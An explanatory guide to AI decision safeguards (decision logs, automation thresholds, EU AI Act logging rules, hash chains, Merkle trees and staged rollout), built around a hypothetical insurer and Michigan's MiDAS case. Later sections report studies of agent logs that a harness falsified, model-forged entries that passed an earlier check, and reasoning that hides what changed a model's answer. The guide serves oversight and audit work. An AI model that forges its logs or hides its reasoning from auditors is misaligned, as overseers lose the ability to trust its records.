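# Safeguards for AI in Operational Decisions: Audit Trails, Automation Thresholds, Testing and Staged Rollout

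## What changes when an AI system takes part in decisions

An operational decision is a choice made in running an organisation that changes something outside the AI system, such as sending a payment, refusing a customer's request or deleting a table from a live database. Until recently, people made most of these choices, and software carried out either their instructions or rules they had written. Organisations now hand part of this work to AI systems. Some of these are AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps by calling software tools such as a policy database or a payment service. An AI system's provider is the organisation that supplies it, and its deployer is the organisation that uses it under its own authority. Customers usually complain to the deployer.

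A hypothetical insurer receives 10,000 small claims a day. Human review costs $6 per claim, and a wrong decision, whether paying a bad claim or refusing a good one, costs $200 on average. Reviewing every claim by hand would cost $60,000 a day. Letting an AI system decide every claim would save that money, but each percentage point of error would mean 100 wrong decisions and a loss of $20,000 a day.

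### The path of one claim

A customer sends in a photograph of a cracked windscreen and a repair bill for $340. The insurer's software combines these with the policy record to form the incoming case. The AI model reads the case and returns an output, such as a recommendation to pay, with a stated confidence of 94%. The next step is a check, by fixed rules, a person or both, of whether the output may take effect. The action is the payment system sending $340. The outcome may take weeks to appear, for example when the customer appeals or an auditor notices a second claim for the same windscreen.

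Each safeguard has a place on or around this path:

- The decision log runs along the whole of it and records what went in, what came out, which version ran, and what people and systems then did (some deployers have a legal duty to keep one).
- The automation threshold sits at the check, and sets the level of confidence, value or risk at which a claim passes from automatic handling to a person.
- A hard limit sits just before the action, outside the model, so that the payment system rejects a sum above a fixed ceiling whatever the model's output.
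- Testing comes before live use, for instance by running the system on last year's claims and comparing its decisions with the right ones.
- A staged rollout governs how many live claims enter the path, starting with a small share and setting conditions for advancing, stopping and going back.

Decisions can go wrong even when the model works well. *Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) describes a global bank whose fraud-detection model made sound predictions but whose process for handling alerts broke down. Alerts went to the wrong team, two teams worked on the same alert, or an alert stayed open because no team was responsible for the next step. Customer-service staff sometimes contacted clients about alerts that the fraud team had not yet checked. The bank's remedy was to map the workflow step by step and reassign responsibility at each decision point.

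### Advising, acting unless stopped, acting alone

An AI system can hold one of three roles on this path, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens when the person in charge does nothing. If the AI advises, a person makes the decision, and a claim waits until someone looks at it. If the AI acts unless stopped, it schedules the payment, which goes out unless a claims handler cancels it within, say, an hour. If the AI acts alone, no person sees the claim beforehand, and the insurer finds the AI's mistakes afterwards through complaints, audits or monitoring.

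A system's role depends on the action, so one system may have several roles. The insurer could let its system pay windscreen claims without approval, hold larger payments for an hour in case someone objects, and only give advice on refusals. A system's official role can also differ from its actual one. If a reviewer approves everything the system recommends, the AI is in effect acting alone.

### Why ordinary software controls fall short

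Companies already control software by having programmers write down what a program should do, test it against known cases and get a colleague's approval before a change goes live. This works because a payroll program that calculates a salary correctly in testing will calculate it the same way in use.

Large language models, the text-generating models on which most AI agents run, offer no such assurance. They usually choose each next piece of text by a weighted random draw, so the same claim can produce different outputs on different runs. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured this variation by having six models attempt each of 19 office tasks ten times. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same request, so the model was the only source of variation. The final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

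Different wording does little harm by itself. Whether the agent called the same tools in the same order mattered more. Yagubyan scored each pair of runs by counting the changes needed to turn one sequence of tools into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sequence and subtracting the result from one. Suppose the insurer's agent looks up the policy, examines the photograph and pays, but on a second run skips the photograph. One step in three has changed, so the pair scores 0.67. The average in the experiment was 0.87. When a model scored 0.90 or more on a task, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it scored lower.

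Differences in the details passed to each tool, such as a search phrase or date format, did not predict failure. This is only limited reassurance for an insurer, because the details in a payment request include the amount to be paid.

The exact percentages from this experiment will not carry over to a current system, because 19 tasks is a small sample and the models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), which included the newer GPT-5, still found differences between runs on identical inputs. It also found that the models ranked in the same order for consistency on question answering as on software repair. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) concludes that gains in capability do not automatically bring gains in reliability, and that the two need separate evaluations.

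Errors are also hard to list in advance. A programmer can write a rule that rejects a claim dated before the policy began, but it is much harder to write rules for every way a model might misread a letter or a photograph. As Lanzolla and colleagues point out, rules-based controls depend on somebody being able to specify the logic of the decision, which becomes more opaque as models grow more complex. At one bank they studied, even a comparatively simple early credit-limit model shifted its decisions unexpectedly when its inputs changed slightly.

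Unforeseen errors may also be the expensive ones. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most failures of AI agents are benign and a few are catastrophic. The insurer's $200 is a sensible average for windscreens, but it is a poor guide to the loss if an agent pays the same claim four thousand times.

An AI system can also repeat a mistake faster than a person can. If a model misreads a policy clause, it can wrongly decide every claim the clause applies to, whereas a claims handler who misunderstands it affects only the claims they handle. If the clause applies to 5% of the insurer's claims, the result is 500 wrong decisions and $100,000 lost each day, and each file may look normal on its own.

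Michigan's unemployment agency had this problem with MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which made fraud findings automatically from October 2013 to August 2015. The software compared claimants' records with their employers' and sent claimants a questionnaire when it found a discrepancy. According to the *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* (December 2020) of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS found claimants guilty of intentional fraud if they did not answer within 10 days online or 14 by post. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same effect, even if the claimant denied any intent. MiDAS then sent out the notices, demanded repayment with a penalty of two to four times the sum and, if the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, intercepted tax refunds. The fraud cases of those 22 months involved 49,910 people, according to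 the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 fully automated findings that had not been appealed. Some accounts give 93%, a figure from an earlier, partial count reported by the Associated Press (2017). The agency's director switched off the automatic findings after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often, according to the same court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The State of Michigan (2022) agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

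MiDAS was, in the court's words, "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed fixed decision trees that the agency had written, and anyone with access could have read them beforehand. The harm came from letting the software apply a bad rule to thousands of people. Involving a person did not reliably prevent wrong findings. Investigators had also handled another 22,589 of the unappealed findings, and the Michigan Talent Investment Agency reversed 44% of those. Nobody assigned cases to the two routes at random, so the gap between 85% and 44% does not measure the effect of human review. But staff who made fraud findings used the same decision trees as the software, which may help explain why so many of the findings were still wrong.

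In MiDAS files, the word "batch" appeared beside any step the software had taken by itself. Years later, an agency witness reviewed one claimant's file and testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings. But the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noticed that each step was marked "batch" and that the steps were seconds apart and well outside office hours.

### How companies sort decisions by ambiguity and risk

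Companies have begun to sort their decisions before handing any of them to AI. *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian, Weill and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (MIT CISR), draws on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies and proposes a matrix of ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is how unclear the answer is from the data. Risk is how much damage a wrong decision does and how hard it is to reverse. The briefing's examples come from One New Zealand (One NZ), a telecommunications company that had more than fifty AI agents running in early 2026.

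| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Division of work | Example at One NZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | AI acts; a human process owner watches for patterns | Selecting customers for a marketing campaign |
| Consequential | Low | High | AI acts within set limits; people monitor and take the exceptions | Upgrading a customer's plan |
| Exploratory | High | Low | People and AI define the task together; people monitor the results | Drafting campaign ideas |
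| Strategic | High | High | People define the decision and answer for it; AI analyses and recommends | Balancing demand and capacity in the network |

The AI's role in a decision can change over time, even if the decision's position in the matrix does not. One NZ's marketing teams still check the customer lists that an agent draws up, although this is a routine task, and they may give the agent more freedom as they gain confidence in it. For dealings with customers, the company started with the constraint that it must never get a price wrong, and used it to work out which decisions to automate and which to leave with a person. It tries new agents on small groups of customers first. Every agent has a named business owner who is accountable for its results. The chief financial officer, for example, was the owner of an agent that reconciles financial accounts.

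All this evidence comes from executives describing their own practice. Sebastian and colleagues do not measure whether companies that sort decisions this way make fewer mistakes than companies that don't, and nine companies are too few to show how common the practice is.

The matrix is still useful for the insurer, partly because its decisions are harder to classify than they look. A single windscreen payment is routine because the sum is small and the bill and the policy determine whether to pay. The rule by which the system handles 10,000 claims a day is consequential, the briefing's category for well-defined decisions with a broad impact. Refusing a claim as fraudulent is different from both, because a false accusation can seriously harm a customer and a claim form seldom shows what the person intended. Michigan's agency treated that judgement as routine and used software that could not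 establish intent. In most of the fraud findings that the state later reversed, the claimant had received money without being entitled to it but had not meant to commit fraud. The insurer could reasonably let its system pay windscreen claims on its own and still send every suspected fraud to a person, with the evidence but without a verdict already filled in.

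## What a decision log has to record

A decision log is good enough if an outsider can find out from it, months later, what data the system received, which version ran, what it did, who approved it and what followed. The MiDAS files did not make this easy. Even the agency's witness mistook automatic findings for an examiner's work. A log's fields must therefore make sense to someone who never worked with the system.

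### The fields and a sample record

The log needs a case number and a time so that an outsider can find the right decision. It also needs the system's inputs, including the customer's files and any documents the software fetched for the model, such as the policy wording in force that day. The log can hold copies of these inputs or references to them. Each reference should come with a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that will no longer match if anyone alters the file.

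Besides the model version, the log needs the prompt (the standing instructions the insurer gives the model) and the insurer's payment rules in use at the time, because changing either can affect decisions as much as changing the model. It also needs the output, the stated confidence, the rule that determined where the claim went next, and every tool call with its parameters, including the amount and account for a payment.

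Here is a record for the $340 windscreen claim, with invented details. The insurer pays automatically only at 97% confidence or above, so this claim goes to a claims handler.

| Question | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Which case, and when? | Identifier and time | Claim C-48213, 3 March 2026, 09:14:02 UTC |
| What did the system see? | Inputs | Photograph and repair bill for $340, as references with hashes |
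| | Retrieved documents | Policy P-7710, clause 4.2 (glass), wording of 1 January 2026 |
| Which version ran? | Versions | Model 2.3, prompt 18, payment rules 7 |
| What did it do? | Tool calls before the decision | Policy lookup (P-7710): active. Photograph check (image reference): cracked windscreen |
| | Output and confidence | Pay $340, 94% |
| | Rule applied | Rule 12: below 97%, send to a handler |
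| Who approved it? | Human action and reason | Handler H-31, authorised up to $1,000, opened the case at 10:02:10 and approved it at 10:02:21: "Bill matches photograph" |
| What followed? | Action | Payment request ($340, account reference, C-48213), confirmed at 10:02:23 |
| | Outcome, added 21 April | Auditor found that the insurer had already paid for this windscreen in January |

The insurer paid twice for one windscreen, and the auditor can find two leads in the record. The agent looked up the policy and examined the photograph but never searched for earlier claims on the car. The handler approved the payment 11 seconds after opening the case, for a reason unrelated to earlier claims. A log of only the recommendation and the approval would have omitted both facts.

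*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) sets out a similar record field by field. Solozobov surveyed more than 25 existing formats and found none that combined the model's output, the rules applied, the links to other systems and the human side of the decision. In the proposed schema, every record must state whether a person overrode the system. If someone did, the record must also include the original output, the new one, the time, the person's role and identifier, and their reason. Outcomes that arrive later go into separate linked records, so nobody has to reopen the original.

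Approvals need as much detail as overrides, or a handler who agrees with every recommendation will leave no trace. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a standard from the security organisation OWASP, under which audit logs of security-critical actions should include the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the outcome.

Solozobov allows three levels of detail to save storage and time. The least detailed level omits the inputs and the model's version, so it fails the outsider's test, though it may suit a system that makes thousands of trivial decisions a second. The insurer handles about seven claims a minute, so it can keep full records. Solozobov assessed the schema by analysing published benchmarks, so it remains untested in a working business.

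### Approvals and waivers beside the technical record

The sample record identifies prompt 18 but not the person who put it into use. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a trail that links the two. It gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model and prompt were live at the time and who had approved them, but in many organisations this information is scattered across configuration files, test records and email threads.

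The audit trail covers the training data, the choice of a model, its adaptation and testing, its release, and its operation, including incidents and updates. An organisation that buys its model starts the trail at the choice of model, and records the exact version, any licence restrictions and the person responsible for the system.

The audit trail records human decisions at each stage as separate events. An approval authorises a step, such as putting a new prompt into use. A risk waiver allows a departure from the usual controls for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a formal statement, for example that testing is complete. Each entry includes the name of the person who made the decision, their reasons, the systems it covers, any conditions and the supporting documents.

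The insurer's trail might record that prompt 18 went live on 1 March with shorter instructions about earlier claims. It might also include a waiver from the head of claims, who had skipped the usual test in order to clear a backlog after a storm.

Ojewale and colleagues divide the software into three layers:

- **Capture** consists of small programs that send an event to the trail when, say, a test finishes or a setting changes. Staff enter approvals, waivers and attestations through a separate tool.
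- **Store** adds each event to the end of the trail, with a hash that links it to the previous event and makes later tampering detectable.
- **Use** lets an auditor check those links, pick out everything that happened to one model or deployment, compare two versions and export the evidence.

All events share core fields, including the time, the person or program responsible, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. Industries can add their own requirements, such as an approval before every release.

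Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version to show that existing software needs few changes to feed such a trail. They did not test whether it helps investigators or changes how companies behave, and they call for studies of both. They also caution that a trail shows the order of events but not their causes. If the insurer's agent stopped searching for earlier claims on the day prompt 18 went live, the prompt is the obvious explanation, but a change to the search tool that same day could have had the same effect.

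### What the EU's AI Act asks of logs

The AI Act defines logs mainly by their purpose. Its text, on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. They must also help the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market and help the deployer monitor it in operation.

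Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) points out that the Act prescribes no minimum contents for the other high-risk systems listed in its Annex III, such as those that assess creditworthiness. The Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a logging standard, but its 32-word specification sets no minimum contents for these systems either. It requires the standard to cover the elements of Article 12.

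Providers can instead base the log's contents on their own risks. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* guide suggests defining the system's purpose, identifying situations that could lead to harm, deciding how to check for each, and then specifying what to log. The insurer, for example, risks paying twice for the same damage and can check for this by searching for earlier claims. Its log should therefore show, for every payment, whether that search ran and what it returned. If the insurer had followed these steps, its log would have had a field for the search, and an empty field is easier to notice than a missing tool call.

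The draft European standard prEN 18229-1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), groups the events to log by the purposes in Article 12. If the insurer's system were high-risk, its events might include these:

| Category in the draft | Possible event at the insurer |
|---|---|
| Hazardous situations relevant to whether the system presents a risk under the Act | The system refuses a claim without reading the policy |
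| Other hazardous situations that may threaten health, safety or fundamental rights | Refusals rise sharply among customers in one district |
| Potential substantial modifications | Staff extend the system from windscreens to injury claims |
| Monitoring after the system goes on the market | An appeal reverses a decision |
| Support for the deployer's monitoring | The queue of claims waiting for a handler exceeds its limit |

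The German engineering association VDE adds that the draft distinguishes changes inside the system, such as in its data or performance, from changes outside it, such as in its users or environment.

A companion draft, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), classifies events by what triggers the log entry. Some triggers come from operation, such as a software error, an unusual input or a user's request. Others come from automated monitoring, which may detect an attack, bias or drift (a change over time in the cases the system receives or in how its outputs relate to the right answers). The rest come from human oversight, such as when a person intervenes. Smith (2026) writes in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the AI Act. Neither standard was final in June 2026.

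Both drafts let the organisation decide much of what to log, based on its own assessment of risk. ISO/IEC also concedes that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. The insurer should therefore expect to add fields as it learns how its system fails, and the April audit has already identified one.

### Failures of delegation and oversight

Software can record its own activity fairly easily. A firm described in *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) set up logging in about 32 person-hours and could then trace its model calls and diagnose errors. But the logs identified only the organisation using the system, not the individual overseeing it. Identifying individuals would have meant changing how users logged in and might have raised privacy problems.

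*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that logs of system events are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI share. Inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors may all look normal when the real failure was that nobody knew who was supposed to check the result. The paper proposes a minimum record of six things, illustrated here with the insurer:

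- **Authority transitions:** the system passes a claim to a handler, who becomes responsible for it.
- **Declared and observed role:** the system officially advises, but handlers accept 99.8% of its recommendations.
- **Oversight checkpoints:** the handler opens the photograph and the bill before approving.
- **Repair episodes:** the customer points out that the bill is for the rear window, and someone corrects the file.
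- **Grounding signals:** the handler and the system are working from the same policy and the same facts.
- **Final decision ownership:** a named person or team answers for the payment.

These would improve the sample record. Eleven seconds is a suspiciously short review, but the record does not show whether handler H-31 opened the photograph. A list of the files the handler opened would show this.

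The paper illustrates its schema with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice. These examples make the gap plausible, but they do not show how often such failures occur or whether the extra fields help investigators find them. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) supports the distinction on legal grounds. The AI Act treats record-keeping and human oversight as separate duties, and a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty without providing any evidence that effective oversight was possible.

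A log that times every approval and lists every file opened could also be used to monitor handlers' productivity. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using logs to justify surveillance of workers, and recommend limiting and recording access to the logs. The insurer could, for example, let auditors see individual review times but show managers only averages.

### Following an agent through several steps and companies

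An AI agent reaches a decision through a series of steps, and the log has to connect them. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes an audit trail that records each tool call with its parameters and links it to the request that triggered it. The software writes one entry before the call and another when the call finishes or fails. If the insurer's payment service crashes halfway through a request, the first entry still shows that the agent tried to pay. Mahale would also record each step's position in the sequence and the identifier of the earlier step whose output it used.

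Customers' replies are harder to record usefully. If the agent offers a repair at either of two garages and the customer writes back, "Mill Road, please," the customer may have authorised the booking or only stated a preference. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026), which proposes a way of labelling agents' actions, found that traces often lack the information to tell a choice from an authorisation. It therefore gives both the same label and warns that the label does not prove the customer agreed to anything. A separate confirmation button would give the insurer a clearer record than any later analysis of the message.

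A decision is harder to trace when several agents contribute to it. The insurer's agent might ask a repair company's agent to price the glass, and that agent might consult a parts supplier's agent. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that no single log then records the whole decision. The logs are also difficult to join because, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), companies have no shared mechanism for combining evidence held by different organisations.

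Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the companion report to that year's Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, say that whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, should keep the trail coherent. This works best if one company controls that layer. Otherwise, Mahale suggests, each company should log a common identifier for the case, and the documentation should name who holds which part of the record. Companies unwilling to share their logs could use what Ojewale and colleagues call signed pointers. The repair company would give the insurer a signed reference to its own log entry, along with a few harmless details such as its model version. An auditor could later check that the entry existed and had not changed, without the insurer seeing the repair company's prices for other customers.

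Shared formats solve part of the problem. OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for tracking requests through software, can connect steps from different services and put them in order. Solozobov finds that it covers only part of a decision's context and omits the reasons for the decision and any assessment of its quality. Another format, W3C PROV, represents which person or program used or produced each piece of data but has no field for a human override. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) leaves converting its own agent records to PROV for future work. Mahale cites a 2026 survey that found no agreed definitions for measuring the quality of agents' execution records. An insurer can use OpenTelemetry to connect the steps, but it will have to define its own fields for approvals, reasons and outcomes and agree on them with its partners.

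### How far to trust a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor would look there to learn why the agent skipped the search for earlier claims. Bengio and colleagues want agent developers to log such reasoning, including plans the agent rejected and the influence of documents it retrieved. Solozobov describes an agent control system, Faramesh, that deliberately leaves this reasoning out. It records the proposed action, the policy version and whether it permitted, deferred or denied the action.

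A model's written reasoning can omit what changed its answer, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and looking at the cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and the rates for current ones may be quite different. But the researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the hints, an advantage that an auditor with a single claim file doesn't have.

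Written reasoning is still worth keeping if the log labels it as the model's output. It can suggest where to look, and other records can sometimes contradict it. For example, if the agent had written that the car had no earlier claims, the list of tool calls would show that it had never checked. The surrounding software records that list independently of the model.

### Reconstructing a decision and reproducing it

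Reconstructing a decision means establishing from the records what happened, while reproducing it means running the system again and getting the same result. The insurer can reconstruct the windscreen decision from the sample record, but would need much more to reproduce it.

Mahale lists what a log would need for an exact replay. It would have to include the key from which the software derived each of the model's random choices, details of the software and hardware that ran the model, and a copy of whatever each tool read at the time, since the customer's policy may have changed. It would also have to label each tool as safe or unsafe to run again. Repeating the policy lookup is safe, but repeating the call to the payment service would send another $340.

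The same request can produce different answers even if the random seed, the number from which software generates its random choices, is fixed or random choice is switched off. Providers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the group, which can change at busy times, can slightly alter the model's calculations. The insurer cannot control this if it rents the model.

Replaying a decision to find out which step caused it also needs care. Mahale shows why with an artificial chain of four steps. The second step retrieves a value *r*, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The fourth produces a value *e*, which copies *r* 90% of the time and is its opposite otherwise. The outcome is 0.5*r* + 0.5*e*, and the first and third steps don't affect it.

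Suppose *r* and *e* were both 1 in one run, so the outcome was 1. If an investigator reruns the chain many times from the first step, *r* and *e* vary again and the average outcome falls to 0.5. Rerunning it from the second step also gives 0.5, so the useless first step and the decisive second step appear to matter equally. If the investigator instead repeats only one step at a time and keeps all later random draws fixed, changing the first step has no effect, while changing the second still lowers the average by 0.5.

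Even this method can miss a decisive step. In about one run in ten, *e* is the opposite of *r*, so the two halves of the outcome cancel out and changing *r* appears to have no effect. Mahale's requirements are untested in a live system, and he acknowledges that some would take a lot of resources to meet. The keys for random choices require no extra resources if developers include them from the start, but nobody can add them later.

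The insurer can investigate prompt 18 without an exact replay. It could run the windscreen claim 100 times with prompt 17 and 100 times with prompt 18, using a simulated payment service, and count how often the agent searches for earlier claims. If the agent searches in 96 runs with prompt 17 and 3 with prompt 18, the change of prompt almost certainly caused the difference. The comparison needs the stored inputs, the policy wording, both prompts and the search tool as it was in March. It also needs model 2.3, which the provider may have withdrawn by the time the auditor finds the second payment.

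## Keeping logs intact, complete and used

The auditor who found the second windscreen payment in April relied on a log from March. A manager who wanted to hide how quickly the handler approved the claim, and who could edit that log, could have changed the case's recorded opening time from 10:02:10 to 09:55:10, making an 11-second review look like a seven-minute one. A tamper-evident log lets an auditor detect such a change, though it does not prevent it.

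### Hash chains

In a hash chain, software computes each entry's hash from that entry and the previous entry's hash. If *rᵢ* is entry number *i* and *H* is the hash function, the entry's hash is *hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁*, *rᵢ*).

A toy hash function shows how this exposes a change. It multiplies the previous hash by three, adds the payment in dollars and keeps the last two digits. The first entry has no previous hash, so the function uses zero. In the last column, someone has changed the second payment from $128 to $950 and recalculated the hashes.

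| Entry | Payment | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $340 | 3 × 0 + 340 = 340 → 40 | 40 |
| 2 | $128 | 3 × 40 + 128 = 248 → 48 | 3 × 40 + 950 = 1,070 → 70 |
| 3 | $615 | 3 × 48 + 615 = 759 → 59 | 3 × 70 + 615 = 825 → 25 |

If the culprit changes only the payment, the stored hash of 48 no longer matches the entry, which now hashes to 70. Replacing 48 with 70 moves the mismatch to the third entry. To remove every mismatch, the culprit has to recalculate the rest of the chain, which changes the final hash from 59 to 25.

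The toy function is easy to defeat, because changing $128 to $928 leaves the hash at 48. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which is designed to make it infeasible to find a second input with the same hash.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree lets an auditor check one record without going through the others. The software hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until a single hash, the root, remains. For 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records, about 15 weeks of the insurer's claims, this takes 20 rounds.

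To prove that the windscreen record is among them, the insurer gives the auditor the record and 20 other hashes, one from each round. The auditor hashes the record, combines the result with the first of the 20, hashes the pair, and repeats this with each remaining hash. If the last result equals the root, the record is the one the insurer logged. The 20 hashes total 640 bytes, and the auditor sees no other customer's claim. Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof.

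*Right to History* (2026) points out that Certificate Transparency already uses Merkle trees to protect billions of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

### Why an outsider needs the latest hash

The insurer's own staff can defeat both methods. Whoever controls the log can recalculate every hash after a change, as in the table, and the new chain will be consistent. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI agents' genetic designs, acknowledges this weakness in the system's own log. Removing entries from the end is even easier, because the remaining chain is still valid.

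The remedy is to deposit the latest hash and the number of entries with someone outside the company. If the insurer's auditor had received "three entries, 59" that evening, the auditor could tell that a log ending in the hash 25 had been changed. Staff could still rewrite anything logged since the last deposit without being detected, so hourly deposits leave fewer entries exposed than daily ones.

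The outsider must be independent. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a log run within the operator's own systems may show tampering, but people must still trust the operator. A timestamping authority, which signs a hash together with the time, is one alternative to an auditor. According to *Mandato* (2026), a timestamp from a qualified provider also creates a legal presumption in the EU that the data have not changed since.

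### Agent Flight Recorder

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) combine these techniques in a prototype that sits between an agent and its tools. It logs each action, from the tool call the model proposed to what changed as a result, and chains the entries together. It also builds a Merkle tree over each group of 100 entries and hashes the tree's root with the previous group's hash: *Rₜ* = *H*(*Mₜ*, *Rₜ₋₁*), where *Mₜ* is the root of group *t*. If a whole group is missing, the next group's hash no longer matches.

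The prototype writes to a public blockchain, a shared database that no single company can rewrite. It publishes only the 32-byte *Rₜ* and a pointer to the previous group. The operator keeps the contents of the entries, encrypted, and can give an auditor the key to a single entry.

On a simulated workload of 10,000 actions, recording took a median of 47.6 microseconds per action, compared with 20.3 for plain logging. Each entry took up 512 bytes, compared with 272. About one action in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds because it closed a group and prepared the blockchain entry, but that is still short compared with the seconds a model may need to read a claim. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate the blockchain fees for 100,000 actions at $2.30 on a low-cost network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. At ten actions per claim, the insurer would pay $2.30 a day on the cheaper network.

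They then tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten different positions:

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% detected | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Showing people different versions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

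The hash chain missed only changes to the last entry, which has no later entry to check it against. Each version of a forked log is internally consistent, so only a comparison with the published hashes revealed the fork. The system raised no false alarms.

These detection rates mostly confirm that hashes work as expected, and the designers chose the attacks. They compared the blockchain with cheaper ways of depositing a hash, looking at cost and at whom people must trust, but did not test the methods side by side. They consider hash chains with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and suggest that a timestamping authority may be better value if both sides can agree on one beforehand. The insurer already has an auditor, so it has little need for a blockchain. A blockchain is easier to justify for disputes between companies that have never agreed whom to trust.

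### What an intact log can get wrong

A hash chain shows that an entry has not changed since the software wrote it, but the entry may have been false from the start. If the insurer's software records that it searched for earlier claims when it did not, the false entry will still pass the hash check.

Some events may also never reach the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their system's goals. *Mandato* says an auditor can use its checkpoints to verify completeness and integrity, but this can only apply to events that reached the log.

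In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain would detect falsified logs from coding agents. An agent's log normally comes from its harness, the software that runs the model and calls its tools. They added a hash chain to one harness and made the harness falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain verified all 28 logs.

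Logs can also lose events by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs had gaps from this or a similar cause yet looked complete. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

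### Finding missing and false entries

The log should come from a service that the agent cannot write to or switch off. The insurer could send every tool call through a gateway that logs the request before passing it on. If only the gateway holds the password to the payment service, a payment request that avoids the gateway will fail.

Dai and colleagues built an independent logger of this kind. It recorded all messages between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. They then compared this record with the harness's own log. They counted an event missing from the harness's log as an omission, and an entry with no match in the independent record as an invention or alteration. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 planted changes. It reported no false or altered entries in 84 genuine logs, but found real omissions by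 SWE-agent in 15 of them. The agents were doing short coding tasks, so the rates may differ for insurance claims.

Sequence numbers are an easier way to detect some gaps. If the gateway numbers its entries and the log jumps from 4,017 to 4,019, entry 4,018 is missing. But a payment that bypasses the gateway never gets a number, so the sequence still looks unbroken.

The insurer can find such a payment by reconciling its log with the bank's records. Every bank payment should have a log entry, and every logged payment should appear in the bank's records. The matching must be one to one, or two payments of $340 could both match a single approval. Dai and colleagues found a similar loophole when they asked a model to forge entries that would pass their comparison. The original check accepted all 35 forgeries that reused a genuine sentence. A stricter version, which let each genuine sentence match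 only once, caught all 50 forgeries in a second round.

A mismatch between records does not always show who acted. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which an agent's log passes every hash check and lists three emails, while the mail server's log shows four. Either the agent or a person using the same account could have sent the fourth. Zhao and colleagues therefore class that email as undecidable under the firm's approval policy until another record identifies the sender. The insurer can avoid this uncertainty by giving its agent a separate login for the payment service.

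Proving a claim about an agent takes more evidence than refuting it. One payment over $500 with no recorded approval disproves the claim "a person approves every payment over $500", provided the record of approvals is complete. To support the claim, an insurer needs a record that the agent can't control and that would have shown any payment that broke the rule.

The insurer can't use bank records to check refusals, because no money moves. It can instead compare the number of claims received with the number in the log. If 10,000 claims arrive in a day and the log shows 9,180 payments, 610 refusals and 207 claims waiting for a handler, three claims are missing from the log.

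### The Post Office Horizon cases

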